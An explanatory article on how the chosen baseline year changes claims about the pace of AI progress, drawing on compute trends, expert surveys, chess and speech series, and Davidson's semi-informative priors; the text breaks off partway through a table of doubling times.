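# How the choice of starting date shapes claims about the pace of AI progress

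## What a starting date does to a rate of progress

The pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the rate at which AI systems, or the resources used to build them, change. Researchers measure it by the scores that systems reach on tests, the length of the jobs they can finish unaided, the price of using them, or the computing power used to train them. The research institute Epoch AI, for example, estimates that the computing power used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Every such estimate compares a later date with an earlier one, called the starting date or baseline. Moving the baseline can change the estimated rate severalfold, even when everyone agrees on the measurements.

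### How a claim about pace is built

A claim about the rate of progress combines a measure, a starting date, an end date, and a rule for drawing a line between the two dates. The period between the dates is the window. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) supplies all four parts for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its table gives a doubling time of 5.3 months for frontier models (those among the most capable in existence at their release), using a regression line over a window from 26 September 2010 to 13 August 2024. This figure is an average over fourteen years, but without the dates it would sound like a fact about AI in general.

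A growth rate is the change in a quantity divided by its original level. CORE Econ's *Unit 9 Uneven development on a global scale*, a chapter of an economics textbook, works through the case of China, where income per person rose from $1,057 in 1960 to $9,658 in 2010. That is growth of 814% over fifty years. Dividing by fifty gives 16% a year, which is far too high, because each year's growth builds on the growth before it. The correct yearly figure is the constant rate that would carry the first value to the last:

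yearly growth rate = (end value / starting value)^(1 / number of years) − 1

For China it comes to 4.52%.

Quantities that compound are easiest to read on a logarithmic scale, which CORE Econ calls a ratio scale. Equal distances on the axis represent equal multiplications, so going from 1 to 2 takes the same height as going from 100 to 200. Growth at a constant percentage rate makes a straight line, faster growth makes a steeper one, and a change in the rate bends the line. On an ordinary scale, the same growth curves upward and always seems to have sped up recently, whichever year the chart begins.

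The doubling time is the time in which a growing quantity doubles. A doubling time of d days means multiplication by 2^(365/d) a year, and one of m months means multiplication by 2^(12/m). Epoch AI's *Data Insights* carried an example in October 2026: the new computing capacity that chip makers add each quarter was doubling every nine months, and 2^(12/9) is about 2.5, the yearly factor that the institute printed beside it. Small differences between doubling times are larger than they look, since halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor. Twelve months means 2-fold growth a year, six months 4-fold, three months 16-fold. (The popular shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate works only for slow growth. At 100% a year it gives 0.7 years, and the right answer is one.)

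A rate of progress depends on the length of the period as much as on the values at its ends. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of the university's AI Index, tracks the price of output as good as that of GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. The price fell from $20.00 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, which the chapter describes as a more than 280-fold reduction in about 18 months. Those dates are 23 months apart. Counting 18 months instead of 23 more than doubles the annual rate of a 280-fold fall, from about 19-fold to about 43-fold.

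### An invented example

Suppose a quantity stands at 100 in 2000, grows 10% a year until 2020, and then doubles every year until 2025. It reaches about 673 in 2020 and about 21,500 in 2025. We can now keep 2025 as the end date, vary the starting date, and draw a line from the first value to the last each time.

| Counted from | Growth a year | Doubling time | Growth from 2025 to 2030 if that rate continues |
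|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 24% | 3.2 years | 2.9-fold |
| 2010 | 34% | 2.4 years | 4.4-fold |
| 2015 | 48% | 1.8 years | 7.2-fold |
| 2020 | 100% | 1 year | 32-fold |

All four rows are correct arithmetic on the same data, but the quantity never grew 24% in any year. The 24% figure combines twenty years of 10% growth with five years of 100% growth. A fourfold difference in growth rates also becomes an elevenfold difference in the forecast for 2030, about 63,000 against about 689,000.

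### End points and fitted lines

The table calculates growth from the two end points alone. The usual alternative is a least-squares fit, which takes the logarithm of every observation in the window and finds the straight line that minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the line and those logarithms. The World Bank's *Methodologies* page defines both methods. The bank fits a least-squares line where the series is long enough, and uses end points for certain demographic series such as population. It warns that the fitted rate represents the whole period and need not match the actual growth between any two dates in it.

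For the invented series, with one observation a year starting in 2000, the rate of progress is 24% when calculated from the end points and 18% when calculated from a least-squares line. The fitted line is flatter because 21 of the 26 observations are in the slow stretch.

The end-point rule also depends more heavily on the first observation than the fitted line does. Suppose the true value for 2000 was 200 instead of the recorded 100. Correcting it lowers the end-point rate from 24% to 21%, but the fitted rate only from 17.8% to 17.1%. With n evenly spaced observations, an error in the first logarithm shifts the end-point slope by 1/(n−1) of the error's size and the least-squares slope by 6/(n(n+1)). For 26 observations, the end-point rule is nearly five times as sensitive. For five observations the two fractions are 0.25 and 0.20, and for three they are identical, so fitting a line to a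 handful of models gives little protection against an unusual starting point.

Even in a longer fit, the observations at the two ends affect the slope more than any others. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task frontier models can complete without writing out their reasoning, tests this by refitting its trend with one model left out at a time. Leaving out GPT-3.5, an early model, lengthened the doubling time substantially, but the error bars also widened enough to include the original estimate. The paper treats this as evidence of robustness, which is fair for the estimate itself. But the wider error bars show that a good deal of the estimate's precision depended on that one early model.

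Every rule for drawing the line still requires choosing a starting date. If the invented series starts in 2020, both rules give 100%.

### Three uses of a starting date

Some claims only describe the past. When Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, the starting date is part of the claim, and changing it would make a different claim. The figures of 24% since 2000 and 100% since 2020 are both correct because they describe different periods.

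Disputes begin with trend extrapolation, which is forecasting on the assumption that a measured rate of change will continue. Epoch AI, for example, recommends its figure of 4-fold to 5-fold growth a year as a baseline for what to expect of training compute, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Choosing a starting date for such a forecast means guessing which period of the past the future will resemble.

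A calculation from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, shows how much depends on that guess. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) starts from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's model o1 and assumes that the past doubling time of 218 days continues. The horizon then reaches one working month after roughly eight doublings, 4.8 years after o1's release. Doubling o1's horizon would bring that date forward by 218 days, while halving the doubling time would bring it forward by 2.4 years. The paper concludes that long forecasts are generally much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to the level of the horizon, and the doubling rate changes with the starting date, as METR's own estimate has.

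An average rate can also serve as a norm for judging current growth. Claiming an acceleration means comparing two rates, so someone has to decide which earlier rate counts as normal. CORE Econ uses China's average growth of 4.52% a year from 1960 to 2010 as a norm when it says that an economy growing 6% this year is doing better than its long-term average. In the invented series, growth in 2025 is 100%, which is ten times the rate from 2000 to 2020. It is only about four times the average from 2000 to 2025, because that average includes the recent fast years, and it is no higher than the rate since 2020.

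### How a starting year gets picked

The starting date is often just the date when records begin. *1.1.1. Atmosphere* is part of a report by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel. A neighbouring passage on sea ice measures the Arctic decline from 1979, when satellite observations began. Nobody chose that year for effect, but it was not necessarily a typical year for ice.

The most popular starting dates in AI are landmarks. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* mainly counts the years of failed attempts at human-level AI from the Dartmouth workshop of 1956, the field's conventional birth date. Others count from 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, from the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012, from the language model GPT-3 in 2020, or from ChatGPT in late 2022, where the Stanford price series starts.

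People remember landmark systems because they were unusually good compared with earlier ones, so measuring from a landmark makes the following years look slow. *AI is Racing Forward*, an essay that rejects the idea of a plateau, reports that critics who argue for one cite a lack of advance in core intelligence since GPT-4 in March 2023. The starting date may have the opposite effect on price trends. If a new product is expensive at launch, a price series that begins there will show a steep fall.

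Some speakers start from the point where they think the method changed. In *25 Years Ago Today*, IoT World Today's anniversary piece on the chess match, Deep Blue co-creator Murray Campbell says capability has increased hugely since 1997. He then narrows the window to the last 10 to 15 years, when deep learning (training many-layered neural networks) came to drive nearly all the attention and value in AI.

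Epoch AI's figure of 4.4-fold growth starts in 2010, and its figure of fivefold growth for leading language models starts in 2020. Both are round years, and 2020 is also the year of GPT-3. The two figures cover different sets of models as well as different periods, so the difference between them cannot be attributed to the starting year alone or read as a slight acceleration.

A speaker's own career can also set the starting date. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey that asked machine-learning researchers whether progress had been faster in the first or the second half of their careers. 67% chose the second half and 10% the first. The median career was six years, so a typical respondent was comparing roughly 2013–2016 with 2010–2013. In *AI Progress Estimate*, written four years before the survey, the economist Robin Hanson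 looked back over the two decades since his own time as an AI researcher and saw no noticeable acceleration. Over thirty years, he thought it fair to speak of a deceleration, because Judea Pearl's classic 1988 book had been such a big advance. Both Hanson and the survey respondents could be right about the years they considered.

Finally, someone may choose a starting date to support a claim. The year 1998 was exceptionally warm because of a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. Skeptical Science's *What has global warming done since 1998?* accuses climate deniers of deliberately starting from that year to insist that warming had stopped. The site is a party to that dispute, but the starting date affects the calculated rate whatever the motive. The IPCC puts warming at 0.05 °C per decade from 1998 to 2012 and at 0.12 °C per decade from 1951 to 2012.

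### Late starts and early starts

A late start leaves a short window, in which a few unusual values can change the slope a lot. farmdoc daily, an agricultural economics publication at the University of Illinois, shows this with American corn yields since 1950. Ten-year trends can swing misleadingly with individual harvests, while trends over long periods vary much less. A late start exaggerates the pace of progress if the unusual values are recent leaps, but it can also understate it, as the 1998 start did. Growth is also slower in the later window of Epoch AI's chip figures, where new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023.

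However, readers can be too suspicious of late starting dates. The IPCC concluded with medium confidence that natural variability and slower growth in the forces that heat the climate contributed about equally to the slower warming after 1998. On that reading, about half of the slowdown had a cause other than the choice of years.

Early starts have the opposite fault. The corn study found that long windows adjust much more slowly when growth changes for structural reasons, and China's average hides such a change. Income per person took 22 years to double after 1960, until 1982, and then 13 years to double again. The average rate of 4.52% a year implies a doubling in under sixteen years. Growth picked up with the economic reforms that began at the end of the 1970s, late in the first doubling.

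Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, criticizes forecasts that extrapolate from what AI can already do. Hanson projected his twenty-year view forward and put human-level AI a century or more away, and other forecasters of the 2010s assumed that computers would continue to be good at whatever programmers could spell out in advance. Deep learning made that assumption outdated within the decade. Erdil grants that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI systems already do at some minimal level. For tasks they cannot do at all, he thinks it is close to useless and prefers to reason from how much computation and data the human brain needs. Choosing a different starting date doesn't solve this problem, because if every system so far has scored zero on a task, the slope is zero from any date.

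A lasting change in slope and a temporary spurt look alike at first. Suppose two forecasters use the invented series to predict 2025 from 2022, after two doublings. The one who counts from 2000 gets growth of 16% a year, and that forecast turns out five times too low. The one who counts from 2020 gets 2025 exactly right. But if growth had dropped back to 10% a year after 2022, the second forecast would have been six times too high. Neither forecaster could have known from the data up to 2022 which would happen.

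## Counting from 1956, from the 1990s and from 2020

Few measurements of AI cover the whole period that people argue about. METR's time horizons begin in 2019 with the language model GPT-2, and even the extended version of Epoch AI's capability index begins only in December 2021. Comparing today's progress with that of the 1990s therefore means using a narrow series that goes back far enough or relying on people's memories.

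### Two series that reach the 1990s

Chess programs have one of the longest records. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another and gives each an Elo rating. A given rating lead always predicts the same share of the game points (about 64% for a lead of 100). Elo works like a logarithmic scale, so the rate of progress is the number of rating points gained per year. The association's top program was rated about 2,140 at the end of 1990, 2,610 in 2000, 2,940 in 2007, 3,240 in 2008 and 3,220 in 2012.

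| Counted from the end of | Points gained a year, to the end of 2012 |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 49 |
| 2000 | 51 |
| 2007 | 56 |
| 2008 | −5 |

Moving the start from 1990 to 2000 hardly changes the rate, because growth over those decades was fairly steady, but moving it from 2007 to 2008 turns the fastest rate in the table into a small loss. The leading program of 2007 ran on a single 1.2 GHz processor, and the leader of 2008 ran on a quad-core machine at 2.4 GHz. Much of that year's 300-point gain was therefore a one-time jump that came with new hardware, and a four-year plateau followed. Ratings were climbing again by the middle of the decade, but someone who measured from 2008 to 2012 would have concluded that computer chess had stopped improving.

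Speech recognition moved less evenly. Its standard measure is the word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, drops or inserts as a share of the words spoken. On recorded telephone conversations IBM reported about 43% in 1995, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015, and Microsoft reported 5.1% in 2017. Counted from 1995, the error rate fell by about 9% a year. Counted from 2004 it fell by 8% a year, and from 2015 by 20%. Most of the difference comes from a slow stretch between 2004 and 2015, when errors fell by less than 6% a year. (The laboratories did not use the same recordings throughout, so these rates are approximate.)

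The speech series also shows why long-running measures of AI progress tend to stop being useful. Professional transcribers get about one word in twenty wrong in these conversations, so by 2017 there was little improvement left to measure. Neither series is much help in judging systems that write software or answer legal questions. The only evidence of progress in AI as a whole since the 1990s is the opinion of people who were there.

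### Robin Hanson's poll

In the summer of 2012 Hanson returned to a conference on uncertainty in AI, a field he had left in 1993. He estimated that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance from its abilities twenty years earlier to human-level abilities, at least in the probability-related areas he knew best. A few others at the conference with twenty years in the field roughly agreed. Over the next five years he asked researchers he ran into at workshops, talks and private events for the same estimate, and added their answers to his post.

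*Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page by the research project AI Impacts, collects the answers in a table. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning and Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation, and most other estimates were also between 5% and 10%. Claire Cardie estimated 20% for natural language processing, while Wendy Hall (computer-assisted training) and Aaron Dollar (robotic grasping) said less than 1%. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint satisfaction problems had already passed human level twenty years earlier.

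Hanson's forecast of a century or more divides the time taken so far by the share of progress made. If 5–10% of the way took twenty years, then at that rate the whole way takes 200 to 400 years, of which 180 to 380 remain.

He asked people to judge their field as they had conceived of it twenty years before, since anyone looking backward can define an area in which progress was great. This is a sensible guard against selecting only the areas that succeeded, but a field that barely existed in 1992 can't appear in the answers, however important it later becomes.

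The answers about acceleration are more revealing than the percentages. Nine people or groups gave one: three saw no change, four saw progress getting faster and two saw it slowing down. All three who saw no change answered in 2012. Three of the four who saw a speed-up answered in 2015 or 2016, and they dated it. David Kelley saw it only in the last two or three years, while Henry Kautz (for language) and Jeff Legault (for robotics) saw it in the last five. So they placed the change at about 2011 to 2013, near the end of the twenty years Hanson had asked about. As in the invented series, the twenty-year average blends a slow stretch with a faster one, and the extrapolation carries that blend forward for centuries. (The summary on the AI Impacts page still says that only one respondent observed acceleration. That was true in 2014, but the table below it has since grown.)

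In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015), Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, tried to explain why researchers expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years when asked directly, while their estimates of past progress in Hanson's poll implied centuries. She noted that the poll's sample was tiny and may have drawn on slow subfields or people who are hard to impress. Hanson also asked his questions in conversation, and the answers agreed with his own view, so he may have encouraged people to agree with him. But Grace also gave reasons to distrust the direct forecasts. People who predict when their own project will finish are usually far too optimistic, and extrapolating from the past is a standard remedy.

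Another of her explanations is that a respondent might picture the fraction covered as growing exponentially and not think of steady exponential growth as acceleration. Then "5%, no acceleration" wouldn't imply the linear progress that the division assumes. If the fraction covered is 5% and doubles every five years, the remaining distance takes a little over four doublings, or about 22 years, compared with 380 years if progress is linear.

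### The same question with a different start for everyone

In the 2016 survey, a larger group of machine-learning researchers answered nearly the same question, but the period began when each respondent started working in their area, rather than a fixed twenty years earlier. Respondents estimated what fraction of the distance between that starting point and software with roughly human-level abilities at the area's tasks had been covered so far.

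AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (2020) turned the answers into forecasts of human-level AI (HLAI). For each respondent, it divided the years in the field by the fraction covered, subtracted the years already worked, and subtracted four more to count from 2020. It used 107 of 111 responses, leaving out people who said their area had already reached human level.

| Respondents | Number | Median years to human level, from 2020 | Implied date |
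|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Everyone in the 2016 survey | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Hanson's poll | about 15 | 372 | 2392 |

Newcomers and veterans can make different forecasts even when they agree about how good AI is now. Suppose human level is 100 on some scale, and an area of AI stood at 0 in 1996, 5 in 2010 and 15 in 2016. A researcher who entered in 1996 has seen 15 points of progress in twenty years, and at that rate the remaining 85 will take another 113 years. One who entered in 2010 has seen 10 points in six years and would forecast 51 years. Both accept the same scores, so the difference between their forecasts comes entirely from the years they joined.

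AI Impacts offers two explanations for the real gap. Most of the progress may have come recently, so that long careers average it with slower years, or less experienced people may think progress is more significant than it is. Most respondents in every experience group, including veterans, said that progress had sped up during their own time in the field, which is some evidence for the first explanation. If newcomers were only overrating their own era, veterans would have had no reason to report a speed-up. However, everyone remembers recent years more clearly, and there were only eight veterans.

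Experience doesn't fully explain the gap between the machine-learning survey's dates and Hanson's 372 years, either. His respondents came from areas the survey did not include, such as knowledge representation and analogical reasoning. The survey's dates are too early if human-level AI requires those areas, and Hanson's are too late if it doesn't or if general methods absorb them.

The 2016 results partly settle Grace's puzzle. The median forecast from past progress was 2056, and one version of the direct question also gave 2056, so the conflict she had noticed in 2015 disappeared once people with short careers answered the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar agreement in its 2023 survey. Extrapolation gave a median of 19 years to human level in the respondent's area, and the direct question gave 24 years to machines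 that outperform people at every task. But asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, which sounds like much the same thing, respondents gave 93 years. Agreement between two of these numbers may therefore be partly luck.

In 2023, respondents' time in the field made no significant difference to their direct forecasts. That fits the view that veterans and newcomers expect similar futures and differ mainly in how many past years they average over. The comparison is loose because the extrapolations and the forecasts come from different surveys.

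### First half and second half

The later surveys repeated the 2016 question about the first and second halves of a researcher's career. Grace and colleagues report the following:

| Survey | Faster in the second half | Faster in the first half |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 67% | 10% |
| 2022 | 56% | 18% |
| 2023 | 60% | 17% |

(The original paper on the 2016 survey, by Grace and colleagues, has 65% and 11% in its table, with 24% answering "about equal".)

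A majority of every sample supports the conclusion that progress has accelerated over the respondents' research careers. The fall from 67% to 60% does not show a slowdown, because the surveys covered different periods. A researcher with six years in the field was judging 2010–2016 in the first survey and 2017–2023 in the third, so the later respondent's baseline already included the progress the earlier one had seen. An area could improve faster every year while a shrinking share of people said so, if the increase in speed became smaller relative to the pace they were used to. The question also asks only about the direction of change, so a researcher who saw a tenfold speed-up would give the same answer as one who saw a slight one.

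The samples are large for surveys on this subject. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the front page for its latest survey, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. But each person received only some of the questions, so most individual results are based on far fewer answers. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15% and found no strong sign that people with particular opinions were more likely to take part, though industry researchers' share of respondents was only 61% of their share of non-respondents.

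### How fast forecasts themselves move

The latest of these surveys came out in September 2026, but AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, the organisers invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, got answers from 10% of them, and analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the companies building the most advanced models are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

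The main result is the year by which researchers see a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That year was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest one. Portfolio describes this as a horizon that shrank from 45 years to 18 within eight years.

This is also a claim about pace, and it depends on its starting date as much as any other. Counted from 2016, the expected date moved more than two years closer per calendar year. But it barely moved between 2016 and 2022, and counted from 2022, it moved about seven years closer per year. Extrapolating the recent rate implies that human-level AI will arrive almost immediately, while doing the same in 2022 would have implied that it would stay decades away forever.

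Changing the baseline even reverses the direction in which the 10% dates moved. Grace and colleagues report that researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 date was therefore two years earlier than the 2022 one but two years later than the 2016 one. Forecasts for individual tasks show a similar reversal. Of 32 tasks, 21 moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but of the 18 for which they compare answers with 2016, 15 had moved later. The claim that experts keep bringing their forecasts forward therefore describes the years since 2022 fairly well but the whole period since 2016 poorly.

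### Reasons for a long memory or a short one

Hanson defends his twenty-year window as an outside view, meaning a forecast based on the record of similar cases rather than on reasons why this time is different. He published in August 2012. That autumn AlexNet won the leading image-recognition competition and started the deep-learning boom, which nothing in the previous twenty years of his field would have given him reason to expect.

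Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, instead counts from GPT-2 in 2019 in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He compares the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in 2023 with that from a preschooler to a bright high-school student, and expects another jump of about that size by 2027. He ignores earlier decades because he attributes the jump to growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which he thinks will continue for several more years.

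That is a better argument for a short window than "things feel fast lately", because it includes conditions under which the window stops being a good guide. Aschenbrenner himself expects that spending can't keep growing this fast much beyond the end of the decade. The argument's weakness is that the schoolchild comparison is a judgement, although the inputs are measurable, and four years with one big jump offer little chance to check whether a given amount of compute reliably produces a given advance in school level.

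### Counting failures from 1956

Davidson takes a different approach to the same decades. In his 2021 report for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, he considers what someone should believe if they knew only how much effort had gone into the field and that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had not yet arrived, without considering how far AI has come. He defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and for no more money. The starting date is an explicit parameter here, so its influence is easy to calculate.

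The model treats every year of research as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success. The simplest way to estimate that chance is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, devised for questions like whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), an illustrated explanation of the report, describes the rule as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is then 1/(n + 2).

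Laplace's rule is absurd at the start. With n = 0 it gives 1/2, so the scientists at the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 should have expected AGI within a year with even odds, and within ten years with a probability of 91%. Davidson's repair is to keep the single imaginary success and choose the number of imaginary failures freely. Call that number k. The chance of success in the first year is then f = 1/(1 + k), which means k = 1/f − 1. After n real failures the chance for the next year is 1/(1 + k + n), or

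chance next year = 1/(1/f + n)

With f = 1/100, for example, a hundred years of failure lower the chance to 1/200. Laplace's rule is the special case f = 1/2.

By 2026 there had been 70 failed years since 1956, 26 since 2000 and 14 since 2012. The formula gives these chances for the following year:

| First-year chance f | Counted from 1956 | From 2000 | From 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 3.6% | 6.3% |
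| 1/100 | 0.59% | 0.79% | 0.88% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 0.31% | 0.32% |
| 1/1000 | 0.093% | 0.097% | 0.099% |

Changing the starting date changes the answer by a factor of 4.5 in the top row but by less than a fifth in the third, because the number of failed years is added to 1/f in the denominator. Someone who starts with f = 1/2 has almost no prior opinion, so the failed years make up nearly the whole denominator, and the answer depends heavily on whether there are 14 of them or 70. Someone who starts with f = 1/300 already thought that AGI would probably take centuries, so another 56 years without it are about what they expected and change their estimate little.

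Seven decades of failed promises are strong evidence only against people who expected quick success, though sceptics sometimes cite them as a reason to expect nothing soon. At f = 1/300, all seventy years together lower the yearly chance only from 0.33% to 0.27%. Davidson makes the same point about his own forecast, noting that a very low probability in this model has to come mostly from having thought the problem extremely hard before anyone tried it.

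The formula extends to longer periods. The chance of failing next year is (1/f + n − 1)/(1/f + n), the chance of failing the year after that is (1/f + n)/(1/f + n + 1), and when we multiply these fractions everything in the middle cancels. That leaves

chance of success within m years = m/(1/f + n + m − 1)

Davidson estimates the probability that AGI is developed in the sixteen years from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036. Counting from 1956 gives 65 years without success. If the chance of success in the first year is f = 1/300, the estimate is 16/380, or about 4%. Counting from 2000 raises it to just under 5%. With Laplace's f = 1/2, the same change raises it from 20% to 42%.

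The important question is therefore what f should be, and Davidson acknowledges that this takes judgement. He looks at how often serious research fields achieved the ambitious technologies they set out to build, how often technologies have transformed work and society, and how long notable mathematical conjectures took to resolve. From these he favours a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. He finds that the starting date doesn't matter very much within that range.

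In his model, the starting date, which he calls the regime start-time, is the point before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of later success. The year 1956 qualifies because people then began to try in earnest, and Epoch AI mentions 1945, when the first digital computers appeared, as another reasonable choice. Choosing 2012 would require arguing that the methods before deep learning were so different that their failure is uninformative about current ones. One can argue this, but the choice of date would then depend on a claim about the technology.

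Very early starting dates cause problems too. People have tried to automate their work since antiquity, and if every year since then counted equally, a year in ancient Rome would matter as much as 2020 as an attempt at automation. Davidson handles this by weighting each year in proportion to the world's population or economic growth at the time, so the early centuries contribute little.

The bigger objection is to counting attempts at all. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of the explanation, *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, calls the framework useless, arguing that there is no clear-cut "first trial" and so it makes no sense to give it a probability. Davidson's defence is that the attempts are only a device for producing a reasonable spread of beliefs about how much effort AGI will need, and that a different device would give similar results. That answers the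 complaint about realism, but the model still leaves out evidence on purpose, including everything that Hanson and AI Impacts asked about. If we have any idea what fraction of the way to AGI we have come, we should use it. The model can't, because its only evidence about progress is that AGI hasn't been built yet.

### Counting compute instead of years

Davidson also tries out attempts that aren't calendar years. In one version, every 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years is an attempt. In another it is every 1% increase in the largest amount of compute anyone has used to develop an AI system. His table of probabilities for AGI by 2036 reads:

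| What counts as an attempt | Low f | Central f | High f | High f, counted from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The probabilities rise down the columns because Davidson expected both quantities to grow quickly after 2020, so that the coming years would contain an outsized number of attempts. Some entries in the compute row also give half the weight to a much later starting date, when the computation needed to run a human brain first became affordable. Part of that row's rise therefore comes from the later start rather than from counting compute.

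Counting compute also changes how much moving the starting date affects the forecast. As a rough illustration, suppose that the largest training runs doubled in compute every two years from 1956 to 2012 and then grew 4.4-fold a year, the average that Epoch AI estimates for the period since 2010. If each 1% increase counts as one attempt, the slower growth gives about 35 attempts a year and the faster growth about 149. The first 56 years then contain about 1,950 attempts and the last 14 about 2,090. Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 therefore removes four fifths of the failed years but only about half of the failed attempts. Even for a forecaster with almost no prior opinion, this roughly doubles the chance of success in the next year, whereas counting calendar years more than quadruples it.

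## Training compute counted from 2012

In that illustration, compute doubles every two years until 2012 because OpenAI estimated roughly this rate for the early decades of machine learning. Its better-known estimate is that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months after 2012. That rate fits the period it covers, but extending it from 2017 to 2023 gives a figure thousands of times too high.

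### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published the estimate in May 2018 in an OpenAI blog post, *AI and Compute*. They estimated the computation used to train individual models, either by counting a network's operations or by multiplying the number of chips by the training time and a guess at how much of the chips' capacity was used. They included only models that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and had enough published detail for an estimate.

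The unit of training compute here is the petaflop/s-day, a day of computing at 10^15 operations per second, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Training AlexNet in 2012 took five to six days on two graphics cards, or about 0.006 petaflop/s-days. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives a figure of about 1,860 petaflop/s-days for DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. That is a 300,000-fold rise, or about 18 doublings, in the 61 months from September 2012 to October 2017. Compute therefore doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than elevenfold a year.

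OpenAI aimed to get each figure right within a factor of two or three. Errors of that size have little effect on a doubling time calculated over 18 doublings. If one of the two end points were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would still be between 3.1 and 3.7 months.

The choice of models matters much more. An appendix to the post lists important results that needed little compute, which Amodei and Hernandez left out of the trend. One is the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Training the transformer took 0.089 units, only 15 times as much as AlexNet and about a twenty-thousandth of what AlphaGo Zero took four months later. A line from AlexNet to the transformer has a doubling time of more than 14 months, although it covers almost the same period as the line from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. Leaving the transformer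 out was reasonable because the post was about growth in the largest training runs, but the resulting rate applies only to those runs.

In November 2019 OpenAI added older systems, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. Compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-running trend of transistor counts on chips doubling every two years. The starting date of 2012 therefore marks a real change in the pace of growth, which Hernandez described as a clear kink in the graph in 80,000 Hours' 2020 interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*. He credited AlexNet, because it convinced people that neural networks could be commercially useful and that larger ones were worth paying for.

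### The slowdown and the re-estimate

The trend ended soon after the post appeared. Lyzhov (2021), in *AI and compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling in the compute used for the largest training run between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten in the previous three years. Staying on the trend line would have required a run using about 100 times as much compute as GPT-3's.

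Lohn and Musser wrote in a January 2022 report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the 2012 model that popularized deep learning. The 2018 post had already counted a 300,000-fold rise by October 2017, so the record had only doubled between then and 2020. Keeping AlexNet as the starting point but moving the endpoint from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3 in May 2020 lengthens the doubling time from 3.4 to 4.8 months.

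Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, then re-estimated the whole history with 123 systems, where Amodei and Hernandez had used 15. They looked for milestones: systems that advanced the state of the art and also had more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or some other sign of being notable. A milestone did not have to use a lot of compute, although the team dropped a handful of systems that used exceptionally little. They divided the history into three eras:

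| Era | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| Deep learning, 2010–2022, without the largest runs | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Large-scale, September 2015–2022, largest runs only | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The large-scale era overlaps with the deep learning era. Sevilla and colleagues think that big companies began a separate line of models with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, using about a hundred times as much training compute as the main trend. For all systems together from 2012 to early 2022, they found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months. It therefore grew 4.3-fold a year, well under half of the 2018 figure.

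### Separating the dates from the choice of runs

Did the difference between 3.4 and 5.7 months come from the starting date, the end date or the choice of systems? Sevilla and colleagues address this in an appendix by fitting their own data to roughly the window that Amodei and Hernandez used, and then to the years that followed. The doubling times, in months, are:

| Window | All systems | Without the largest runs | Largest runs only |
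|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.0 (from 2015) |
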